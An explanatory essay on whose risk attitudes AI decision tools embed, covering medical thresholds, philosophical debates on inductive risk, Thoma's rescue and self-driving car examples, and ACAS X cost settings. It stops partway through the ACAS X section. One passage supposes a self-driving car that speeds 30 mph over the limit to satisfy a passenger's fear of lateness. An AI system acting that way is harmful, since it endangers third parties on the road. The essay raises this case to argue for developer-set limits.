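# Whose preferences an AI risk tool contains when its decisions fall on other people

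## How a risk decision comes to contain someone's preferences

An AI risk tool is software that estimates how likely some harm is and often recommends or takes an action. Such tools are used in hospitals, aircraft, cars and armed forces. Choosing an action also requires judging how bad each outcome would be and how much risk is acceptable, and people disagree about both. Any tool that recommends or takes an action therefore contains a judgment about both, even if nobody meant to include one. This is most problematic when the consequences fall on people who neither designed nor use the tool.

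Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of engineering at Stanford University, describes a case in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* (2025). A patient's mammogram was essentially negative apart from a minor imaging problem. A needle biopsy was also negative, though the image was still a little fuzzy. An AI system recommended a surgical test based on the image and the patient's age. The patient was less risk-averse than the system. She also knew her own and her family's medical history, had a second medical opinion, and wanted to avoid possible infection and a painful recovery. She declined the test and is still free of cancer twenty-five years later.

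Paté-Cornell writes that the decision turned out to be the right one, but the good outcome is weak evidence that it was. If the chance of cancer was, say, one in twenty, about nineteen of every twenty women who declined would have stayed well, including women for whom declining was a poor choice. The decision was right if it made sense given what the patient knew and wanted at the time.

The patient and the system also differed in several ways at once. She had facts that the system lacked, so her own estimate of the probability may have been lower. Her dislike of surgery concerns how bad an outcome is, which is separate from her attitude to risk. Paté-Cornell adds her time value, meaning how much less a distant harm mattered to her than a near one. Any of these alone could have led her to refuse, and Paté-Cornell gives no figures that would separate them.

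A recommendation like this can involve four parties. The designer builds the tool. An organisation, such as a hospital, deploys it and often adjusts its settings. The decision-maker has the authority to accept or reject what the tool recommends. Affected persons bear the consequences of the decision without making it. In the biopsy case, the patient was deciding about her own body, so she could correct a mismatch by rejecting the recommendation. A pedestrian in front of an automated car or a civilian near a military target has no chance to reject it.

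### Information and decisions

Paté-Cornell separates two uses of AI in risk management, processing information and suggesting or carrying out decisions. In her 2023 conference paper *Two different aspects of biases in the use of AI*, she wrote that handling information is "not truly free of values", because someone chooses the data and the focus, but that it tends to be more neutral about risk than an automatic decision. Her 2024 article in the journal *Risk Analysis* took up the decision side. Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, list the questions it raises, including how to identify the risk attitude that a tool implies and whether to modify the results before using them. By 2025 Paté-Cornell drew the distinction more sharply, holding that information should be neutral and that decisions are not. She grants that bias can enter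 through the training data, the processing and the reader's interpretation, but she holds that one can generally verify facts, whereas there is no "right" risk attitude to check a decision against.

If the separation holds, it is useful because experts could check a tool's probabilities once for everyone, and each decision-maker could add their own preferences afterwards. Philosophers of science debated almost exactly this arrangement in the 1950s.

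Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that value judgements are part of the method of science itself, as well as of choosing topics and using results. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. Accepting one therefore means judging that its probability is high enough, and how high is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, sets out this argument as three premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.

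Jeffrey (1956) rejected this premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A physician about to inoculate children needs more confidence in it than a veterinarian about to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who makes a single decision to accept or reject the batch for both will fail one of them, and adopting the strictest standard makes the answer wrong for everybody with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution was to give both the same probability and let each apply their own utilities. Paté-Cornell's distinction is the same idea, with software in place of the scientist.

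Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that reporting that the probability is *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that this requires a value judgement too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that this was one of the strongest objections to his view and that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

This regress is perhaps the lesser worry for the builder of a risk tool, since a probability can be reported with its uncertainty. The choices people make before there is any probability to report are harder to deal with. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, follows these choices through research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of cancer in rats that became central to regulation. Pathologists have read the liver slides from its female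 rats at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time even though the slides were the same. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree and settled the matter by majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, making dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all malignant will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, at a cost to industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists could not remove this problem, because they could see toxic damage in the livers of the heavily dosed rats. The choice also affected regulation, as Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after the third reading of the slides.

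If a developer trains a classifier on slides like these, its probabilities will reproduce one group's way of settling borderline cases. The probabilities will therefore partly reflect a judgement about which error matters more, even though they look like pure information. Testing the classifier's accuracy against the same group's labels will not reveal this.

Douglas argues that values enter only through the consequences of error. Wanting a claim to be true is still no reason to believe it, and values matter little where an error is extremely unlikely or would harm nobody. The wider debate continues. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, replies that Rudner's paper "establishes no such thing". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning, using the example of a public challenge to predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding from the low scores that lives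 are hard to predict could make social policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could inflate expectations of algorithms and misdirect public money.

The distinction still holds, but only as a matter of degree, which is closer to what Paté-Cornell wrote in 2023 than to the 2025 version. A tool that only reports a probability leaves the largest value judgement, where to set the threshold, to somebody else, but smaller value judgements have already gone into the probability.

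### From two harms to a threshold

*Rational decision making in medicine*, a review of theories of clinical choice, notes that evidence lies on a continuum, but a doctor either acts or does not. Connecting the two requires a decision threshold, the probability above which a tool acts, alerts or recommends action.

A utility is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is to a given person or organization. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. On the standard theory, which Paté-Cornell adopts, a rational decision-maker chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

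Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease. Write C_FP for the harm of an unnecessary action (a false positive) and C_FN for the harm of a missed case (a false negative), each in comparison with having chosen correctly. Acting does needless harm with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Holding back has an expected harm of *p* × C_FN. Acting is the better option when the second quantity is larger than the first:

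*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Doctors know this result from the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The two formulas are identical if C_FN replaces B and C_FP replaces H.

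The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms, so we can calculate that ratio from the threshold. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so whoever adopts it treats one missed case as being as bad as nine unnecessary actions. This ratio is the error exchange rate. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%, and in effect regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. They suggest labelling the threshold axis of their graphs "preference". By this they mean how the doctor values the outcomes for a given patient, often after a discussion with that patient, so the preference already involves two people.

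Specialists disagree about which exchange rates are reasonable. Vickers and colleagues stop their graph at 20%, because they would think it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. A later prostate study, *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, tested its risk model at 20%, 25% and 30%. Compared with a fixed cut-off on a blood marker adjusted for prostate size, the model at 25% avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30% it avoided 65 biopsies and missed six more cancers. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% therefore avoided 21 more biopsies but missed six more cancers, or one cancer for every three and a half biopsies avoided. Someone with an exchange rate of nine to one would reject that change. Someone with the rate implied by a 30% threshold, about 2.3 to one, would accept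 it. The study presents its thresholds as different trade-offs and warns against using them as universal cut-offs.

### Two patients with the same facts

The formula so far assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who looks only at the average outcome. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* gives the usual definitions. Between two options with the same average, a risk-averse person prefers the safer one, a risk-seeking person prefers the riskier one, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent. A risk-averse person may even accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome.

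Mathematically, risk attitude is the curvature of the utility function U(x), and Paté-Cornell measures it in the standard way, as −U″(x)/U′(x). Here U′ is the slope of the function at x and U″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If each further unit of money or health is worth less to someone than the one before, the curve flattens as x grows, U″ is negative, and the measure is positive, which means the person is risk-averse. A straight line gives zero. Paté-Cornell calls x a potential loss, but the formula gives a positive number for a risk-averse person only if more x is better. If x is the size of a loss, the minus sign must be removed.

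An invented example shows what the curvature does. A test costs the patient a certain loss of 1, in discomfort and lost time. It prevents a possible loss of 10, which will otherwise occur with probability *p*. Let the patient be risk-averse, with the exponential utility function U(x) = −e^(−ax), where *a* is greater than zero and x is the change in her welfare, so that a loss of 10 is x = −10. For this function −U″/U′ equals *a* everywhere, and a single number describes her risk aversion. With the test her utility is −e^a. Without it her expected utility is −[*p* × e^(10a) + (1 − *p*)]. The test is worth taking when

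*p* > (e^a − 1) / (e^(10a) − 1).

For a risk-seeking patient, *a* is negative, and the utility function becomes U(x) = e^(−ax), without the leading minus sign, so that more welfare still means more utility. The threshold formula stays the same.

| Risk aversion *a* | Threshold for taking the test | Choice at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (risk-seeking) | 15.1% | decline |
| near 0 (risk-neutral) | 10% | decline |
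| 0.1 | 6.1% | decline |
| 0.2 | 3.5% | accept |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | accept |

As *a* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 10%, which agrees with the earlier formula. An unnecessary test adds a loss of 1. Missing a case adds a loss of 9, because the miss has a loss of 10 and the test would have had a loss of 1.

Two patients both face a 5% risk. The first is risk-neutral and declines the test because its certain loss of 1 is greater than the average loss of 0.5 without it. The second, with *a* = 0.2, takes the test because she finds a 5% chance of losing 10 about as bad as losing 1.4 for certain. They agree about the facts and the size of every loss, and neither has made a mistake. A tool with a 10% threshold would advise both patients against the test. That advice would suit only the first patient, however accurate the tool's probabilities.

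A risk-neutral person who thought a missed case 28 times as bad as a needless test would also use the second patient's threshold of 3.5%. An outsider who saw only the threshold could not tell which of the two people had chosen it. The same problem affects any attempt to infer preferences from a tool's behaviour.

The direction of the effect depends on whether the test is the safe option, as it is in the example, where its downside is certain. Surgery can go wrong, and when an action is itself a gamble, greater risk aversion can raise the threshold for taking it instead of lowering it. Calling the system in the biopsy case risk-averse assumes that the risk that mattered was missing a cancer.

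### Where preferences enter

Paté-Cornell describes a utility function that analysts embed in the algorithm. Few of the tools in use have such an explicit function, and preferences enter them in several ways.

The first choice is what to predict. Djulbegovic and colleagues distinguish a threshold for the probability of having a disease from a threshold for the probability of the bad outcome that treatment should prevent. Blood thinners, for example, prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose that treatment seriously harms 1% of patients and halves the risk of the bad outcome, which 20% of untreated patients with the disease suffer. These figures are invented. If the harm of treatment and the bad outcome are equally bad, treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease passes 1% / (50% × 20%), or 10%. For a patient who certainly has the disease, the threshold for the outcome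 is 1% / 50%, or 2%. Both thresholds reflect the same preferences. If a hospital switched from predicting the disease to predicting the outcome but kept its 10% cut-off, it would require five times the risk that those preferences justify before treating a patient.

Preferences are more explicit when a decision rule weights one outcome against another. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a factor for how much the patient minds that harm compared with the disease. A patient who dreads bleeding twice as much as a clot has a factor of two, and the probability of disease above which she would be treated rises from 10% to 20%.

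The choice of time horizon also reflects a preference. A tool that predicts events over five years leaves out anything later, which favours people who care most about the near future. The woman in the biopsy case was weighing surgery within weeks against a cancer that might have appeared decades later.

Thresholds often have no traceable author. Many guidelines on blood clots class a five-year risk of recurrence above 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how these figures were calculated. Douglas similarly notes that researchers usually take their levels of statistical significance from the tradition of their field or from their statistical software. Thresholds in machine learning can also be defaults. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) describes a classifier that gives a positive prediction of prostate cancer at 0.5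 or above. If a clinic acted directly on that output, it would be treating a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. Hardly any patient or doctor believes this, and the threshold could have been set at 0.5 without anyone believing it.

Training data can also carry preferences. The labels may reflect one way of settling doubtful cases, as they did with the dioxin slides. A tool that learns from past decisions picks up whatever caution those decisions contained, and Paté-Cornell warns that they may come from a crowd of people acting in a different environment. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, may have no utility function that anyone can read. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, nevertheless found surprisingly diverse risk preferences when such models made decisions.

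The designer makes most of these choices, and the organisation that deploys the tool makes some. The person with formal authority usually sees only the recommendation. Paté-Cornell noted in 2023 that managers, commanders and doctors do not always know what goes into it. She thinks many patients simply adopt the advice because the algorithm generally draws on more knowledge than they have. The Society for Risk Analysis has announced a study of what it calls "agentic loafing", in which clinicians stop using AI as a tool and start ratifying its judgements. Where that happens, the preferences of whoever set the threshold determine the decision.

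### Matching the tool to the decision-maker

Paté-Cornell's remedy requires access to the risk attitude inside the tool and knowledge of the decision-maker's own, so that an analyst can adjust the tool to match the decision-maker. This is the right remedy for the biopsy patient because it would have given her advice based on her own caution, and she was the one who would live with the result.

The 2025 article says much less about people who are neither decision-makers nor users, although in 2023 Paté-Cornell mentioned the preferences of those on whom a decision falls. The article mainly fits the tool to the decision-maker or user, including the commander in its military case, but it allows for adjustment to "a homogeneous group of people affected" and treats society as one very large decision-maker. Groups of affected people are seldom homogeneous. The two patients in the invented example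 had the same probability and the same losses, yet no single threshold suited both. Before society can be treated as one decision-maker, someone must decide how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and the expected-utility framework does not provide a way to do this.

Who bears the risk also matters morally. A patient who accepts a 5% risk of cancer accepts it for herself, but a commander with the same tolerance for risk may be accepting it for other people. A tool that matched his attitude perfectly would pass Paté-Cornell's test even if nobody had asked those people. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses aligning agentic AI systems, which carry out complex actions with little supervision, with users, developers and society. These groups can want different amounts of caution from the same system, and somebody then has to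 decide whose preferences should count.

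## A rescue centre and a car changing lanes: whose caution should count

Self-driving cars and trading programs make decisions without continuous human input, yet nobody can sensibly hold them morally responsible. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma therefore treats such a system as a moral proxy, an artificial agent that decides on behalf of a person or institution. It could act for the individual who uses it or whose task it has taken over, such as a driver or a rescue coordinator, or for the designers and regulators who control many such systems at once. The moral proxy problem, as Thoma calls it, is whose proxy the system should be. She argues that these two groups have reason to want different attitudes to risk, even if they agree about every fact and the value of every life.

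### One rescue and one lane change

Thoma's first example is an automated rescue centre with one team and two fatal accidents. If the team goes to Accident 1, it will certainly save one person. If it goes to Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The team would save an average of 1.5 lives at Accident 2 and 1 at Accident 1, so a risk-neutral centre always chooses Accident 2. Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose Accident 1, even with time to think, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. The average at Accident 2 is then 1.02 lives, so a risk-neutral centre still sends the team there.

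Caution about money often comes from a curved utility function, but that explanation does not apply here, because the third life saved is worth as much as the first. Someone who still prefers the certain rescue is cautious about value itself, which Thoma calls pure risk aversion. The usual way of building artificial agents excludes it. Designers write an objective function, which defines the quantity to maximise or minimise and the weights between goals, and then program or train the system to achieve the best average. If the function counts every life equally, the system will be risk-neutral about lives.

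Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility does allow pure risk aversion. As Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, the calculation starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(*p*). *p* is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. At Accident 2, the worst outcome is that nobody survives and the improvement is three lives, so the gamble is worth 3 × r(0.5). That equals 1.5, the ordinary average, if r(*p*) = *p*, and 0.75 if r(*p*) = *p*², which is risk-averse. The certain rescue is worth 1 on either function, so the risk-averse coordinator chooses it while valuing all lives equally.

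In Thoma's other example, a self-driving car in Britain is approaching a person who is stumbling at the side of the road, while a car with two passengers comes up from behind in the right-hand lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if it stays in its lane and 0.002 if it changes lanes. Thoma expects that many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

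This example is weaker than the rescue. A driver who stays in lane accepts three times the chance of killing somebody, and must therefore regard a crash that kills two people as more than three times as bad as one that kills one. Buchak's theory does not easily produce that preference. With functions of the form r(*p*) = *p*^k, staying is the better choice only if k is above about 480, and someone with such a function would treat a 50% chance of any benefit as practically worthless. Drivers may well stay in lane, but perhaps because changing lanes is an action that puts two uninvolved people in danger. Thoma asks her readers to suppose that all other morally relevant factors are equal, but it is hard to be sure that their intuitions reflect that assumption.

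### The same choices made many times

A human coordinator may face such a choice once in a career, but a software designer settles it for every centre that uses the software. Thoma therefore considers 100 rescues with the same choice in each. She assumes the outcomes are independent, meaning that the result of one rescue carries no information about the others. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5% (an exact calculation gives about 0.04%). For the car, she considers 100,000 independent choices. Staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

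Thoma concludes that a proxy for users may need to be risk-averse in individual choices, or at least have a setting that lets users make it so. A proxy for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral, because this almost certainly has better results overall. If one person chose the certain rescue when facing the choice once but the gamble when facing it a hundred times, those choices would be hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. But the coordinator only ever faces the single choice and the designer only ever faces the hundred, so neither is inconsistent.

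The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the gamble is. In the 34% version, 100 rescues at Accident 2 save 102 people on average but have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100. It would take more than 33,000 rescues to bring the chance of saving fewer than one person per rescue below 0.5%. A large car manufacturer could reach such numbers, but a regional rescue service could not. When the gamble is only slightly better, the service is therefore in nearly the same position as the individual coordinator, even though it sets the policy.

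Both answers have drawbacks. If designers follow their users' caution, more people will almost certainly die overall, and this answer implies that regulators should not step in to prevent it. If designers impose risk neutrality, rescue centres will often save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain. Companies and governments will also gain control over decisions that individuals used to make, and users will have to live with the results of choices they would have rejected. Thoma thinks spreading responsibility across designers and users does not avoid the problem, since somebody must still decide whether to design for the single choice or for all 100,000.

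Thoma finds liberal neutrality a promising argument for the users' side. It holds that because reasonable people disagree about risk, companies and governments should let individuals decide, for example through adjustable settings. This argument suits the patient in the biopsy case, who was deciding about her own body. It is much less convincing for the lane change. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs, and the self-driving car's passenger is the one person in the example who is in no danger. The passenger's setting would determine which strangers the car endangers.

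### When decisions fail together

The argument for risk neutrality depends on errors being independent. Cars with the same software may all misjudge the same situation in the same way, whereas human drivers misjudge speeds in different ways and at different times. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated, and they cite the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading.

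Suppose a single software fault determined whether all 100 rescues succeeded or all failed. Always choosing Accident 2 would still save 150 people on average, but it would save 300 people half the time and nobody the other half. This is the original gamble multiplied by a hundred, so repeating it does not reduce the spread.

Weaker correlations between rescues matter too. If the correlation between any two rescues is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of people saved in *n* rescues is 1.5 × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)). When ρ is zero, this spread grows with the square root of *n* while the average grows with *n*, so the average eventually dominates the spread. When ρ is greater than zero, the spread also ends up growing in proportion to *n*, and further repetition stops helping. The table gives approximate results for 100 rescues at Accident 2.

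| Correlation between rescues | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 150 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 150 | 17% |
| 1 | 150 | 50% |

A rare fault can have the same effect on the cars. The 0.1% chance of a crash could be an average of two possibilities. There is a 98% probability that the software judges approaching cars well and the true chance is 0.05%, and a 2% probability that an update has introduced a fault and the true chance is 2.55%. Over 100,000 lane changes, the average number of deaths is still 200. Usually about 100 people die, but one time in fifty about 5,100 do, compared with about 300 if the cars had stayed in lane. A regulator could refuse that gamble for the same reason as Thoma's cautious coordinator.

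In practice these deaths would happen over time. A crash rate of 2.55% would cause about 25 crashes in the first thousand lane changes, and a manufacturer that monitored its cars would withdraw the update. Staying in lane also relies on software, which could misjudge pedestrians just as consistently. Caution therefore does more good in testing updates and releasing them gradually than in each manoeuvre. Thoma's conclusion about designers holds where failures are independent or where the designer can detect a shared fault early. Otherwise, a designer has the same reasons for caution as an individual.

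### What an affected person would want

In both answers, Thoma leaves out the preferences of the people who might die. The accident victims, the pedestrian, and the two passengers in the other car neither use nor design the system. They probably care most about their own chance of survival, and caution about the total number of deaths may not reflect their preferences.

The team can save one person at Accident 1 or might save three at Accident 2. If the four people know where they are, each wants the team to come to them, whatever their attitude to risk. Now suppose that they must choose before they know which of the four they will be. Sending the team to Accident 1 gives each of them a 25% chance of surviving, and sending it to Accident 2 gives each a 37.5% chance. Even a very cautious person should prefer 37.5%, because when the only outcomes are living and dying, the option with the higher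 chance of living is also the safer one. *Rawls' veil of ignorance supports maximizing expected value*, an online forum discussion, makes the same argument about a group of 500 people, where one option gives each person an 80% chance of survival and the other 90%. The writer adds that a decision-maker who refused the risk would be refusing it for their own emotional benefit.

Real victims, however, are already at one accident or the other. Buchak (2017) proposes a rule, the Risk Principle, for making decisions on behalf of someone else. As Mogensen reports it, a decision-maker should use the person's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak thinks it is reasonable, though close to the limit, to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. In her formula, r(0.5)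 is then 1/6, so a 50% chance of saving three people is worth half as much as saving one for certain.

Buchak supports the principle with the example of a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off before repairing them, but not to arrive late because of the repair. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to worse outcomes but ignores the harm of denying them a chance of better ones. The rescue centre illustrates this objection, because choosing Accident 1 is the cautious option for the coordinator but takes away the only chance that the three people at Accident 2 have. The coordinator has no option like repairing the seatbelts, which would only delay the passengers.

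The Risk Principle concerns decisions for one individual, and Mogensen describes two ways to extend it to a group. A decision-maker can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and be cautious about the total, or assess each person's prospects using that person's own attitude to risk and then add up the results. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes supports the second method. He describes a lottery that can be arranged in two ways for two people. Their combined welfare is the same under either arrangement, whichever ticket wins, but both people prefer the same arrangement. A decision-maker who looked only at the total would have no reason to choose the one they both prefer.

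The two methods give different answers for Thoma's 100 rescues. Suppose everyone has the risk function r(*p*) = *p*². A decision-maker who is cautious about the total chooses Accident 2, because the total will almost certainly exceed 100. If each person is assessed separately, the 100 people whom the team would certainly save at Accident 1 have a value of 1 each, or 100 altogether. The 300 people at Accident 2 each have a 50% chance of survival, which has a value of 0.25, or 75 altogether. This method favours Accident 1, and would do so even after a million rescues, because repeating the policy doesn't give any of the 300 people a second chance. Thoma's argument from large numbers therefore works for designers but not automatically for the people affected.

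Philosophers also disagree about whether choices made in ignorance of one's position are a good guide. Buchak uses such choices to argue for giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, replies that her method recommends some choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The 25% and 37.5% figures depend on an assumption of this kind. Without it, a designer cannot claim that the people at Accident 1 would have agreed to the gamble.

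### Imposing risk without consent

The driver with the broken seatbelts could ask the passengers for permission, but the people in Thoma's examples have given none. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, whose *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) was reviewed at Jotwell, argues that exposing someone to a risk without justification is wrong even if no harm follows.

One way to respect this would be to give everyone at risk a veto. In the lane example, the pedestrian would veto staying in lane and the passengers in the other car would veto changing, which would leave the car with no permitted choice. Driving to work and cooking in a block of flats also put other people at some risk. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, discusses the objection that a right against being put at risk would rule out all ordinary activities. One reply is that a risk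 violates the right only above some threshold. Another is that the right is not absolute and anyone who infringes it owes compensation, though compensation does little for someone a car has killed. Holm finds serious practical problems with both replies, and thinks the objection appears fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, keeps the right but allows exceptions. Exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A low total number of deaths is not enough to meet this criterion. Changing lanes kills fewer people on average, but it is worse for someone who is always in the other car. That person faces a 0.1% risk if the car changes lanes and none if it stays. Someone who is equally likely to be the pedestrian or either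 of the two passengers faces a risk of about 0.07% if the car changes lanes and 0.1% if it stays. A regulator using Hansson's criterion would need to know how often the same people are in each position, as well as how many would die.

Contractualists believe that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, but there is also disagreement about when the justification has to hold. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (Holm, 2018) compares judging this by people's prospects beforehand with judging it after the outcome is known. Beforehand, a regulator can tell the passengers in the other car that their risk is small and that the pedestrian's would have been three times as large. If a crash then kills them, this justification is much weaker. Holm argues that the later standpoint remains defensible, though he recognises that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

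### Proxies, tools and third parties

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for an AI agent that acts for a user. A proxy agent represents the user and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of achieving good outcomes. Its developer sets its attitude to risk or limits the range of attitudes available, and users choose between products by their track records. They base this on the broker Charles Schwab's menu of investment portfolios. In a hypothetical calculation for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio, whose largest loss was 14.0%, and to $892,028 in the aggressive one, whose largest loss was 44.4%.

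An investor who chooses the aggressive portfolio is risking her own savings, but people near a self-driving car don't get to choose how cautious it is. Under the proxy model, that depends on the user's attitude to risk, and a user's caution about one thing can make the system reckless about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very risk-averse about being late. The car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, so it endangers everyone else on the road. The researchers consider it unacceptable to match a car to users with reckless preferences, and one of the designs they discuss follows the user's attitude only within limits that the developer sets.

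The tool model gives the developer more power to protect outsiders, and Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that developers have moral duties to everyone their products affect. The model does not require developers to make their tools risk neutral, since they could also sell cautious ones. But the developer's customers are the users, and the track records their report proposes for an AI travel assistant, such as the percentage of flights missed and the time spent in airports, describe results for users. Third parties would need a different record, showing whom the system had put at risk and how often. The report also warns that a few companies may end up making decisions that millions of people used to make, with little democratic oversight. Thoma shares this worry about giving designers control.

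### Human or algorithm

Many people would prefer a human to make such decisions. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority preferred the human in every country. A short description of the human's expertise increased this majority by only three percentage points. A short description of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by eleven points, and both descriptions together reduced it by eight. Among people with good experiences of algorithms, information about the algorithm reversed the preference.

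Other studies have found more support for algorithms. *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), a preliminary study, found people about equally divided when they had no information about either decision-maker. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, respondents chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time, but leaned towards a human as the stakes rose. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of people affected by decisions about redistributing money preferred an algorithm. The difference in stakes may explain part of the disagreement, since most decisions in the six-country survey involved serious risks.

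These surveys asked who should decide, not whose attitude to risk the decision should reflect. A respondent might prefer a human decision-maker because they expect more caution, or because they want someone they can hold responsible. But a human also has their own attitude to risk. If a human coordinator replaced the software and chose the certain rescue, the decision would reflect the coordinator's caution instead of the designer's, and the people at Accident 2 would still have had no say.

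## Aircraft collision avoidance: preferences written as costs

An aircraft collision-avoidance system warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and tells them to climb or descend. Regulators worldwide require large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The engineers who designed its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), assigned one numerical cost to a near collision and another to an alert, and had a computer work out when to alert. They published an early set of these costs, so outsiders can see how many alerts they treated as equivalent to one near collision.

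TCAS works by rules. It extends both aircraft's paths in a straight line and alerts the pilots if the aircraft would soon pass too close (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). A traffic advisory points out the other aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells the pilots which vertical manoeuvre to make. Engineers spent decades adding rules to cope with poor sensor data and with pilots who react in different ways. The balance between missing a collision and alerting needlessly depends on all these rules together, and changing it is slow. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*).

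The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, began formal research on a replacement for TCAS in 2009. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to design TCAS, developed the new method.

### How costs become advisories

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, use five variables to describe an encounter between two aircraft: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory, including how long the pilot will take to respond to it. Dividing each variable into steps gives about 8.7 million possible states.

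A probabilistic model describes how one state leads to the next. Without an advisory, each aircraft's vertical speed changes slightly at random every second. After a first advisory, the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. The system can later strengthen the command to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction, and the pilot responds to these changes in three seconds.

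The engineers also gave each event a cost:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Reversed command | 0.01 |
| Strengthened command | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

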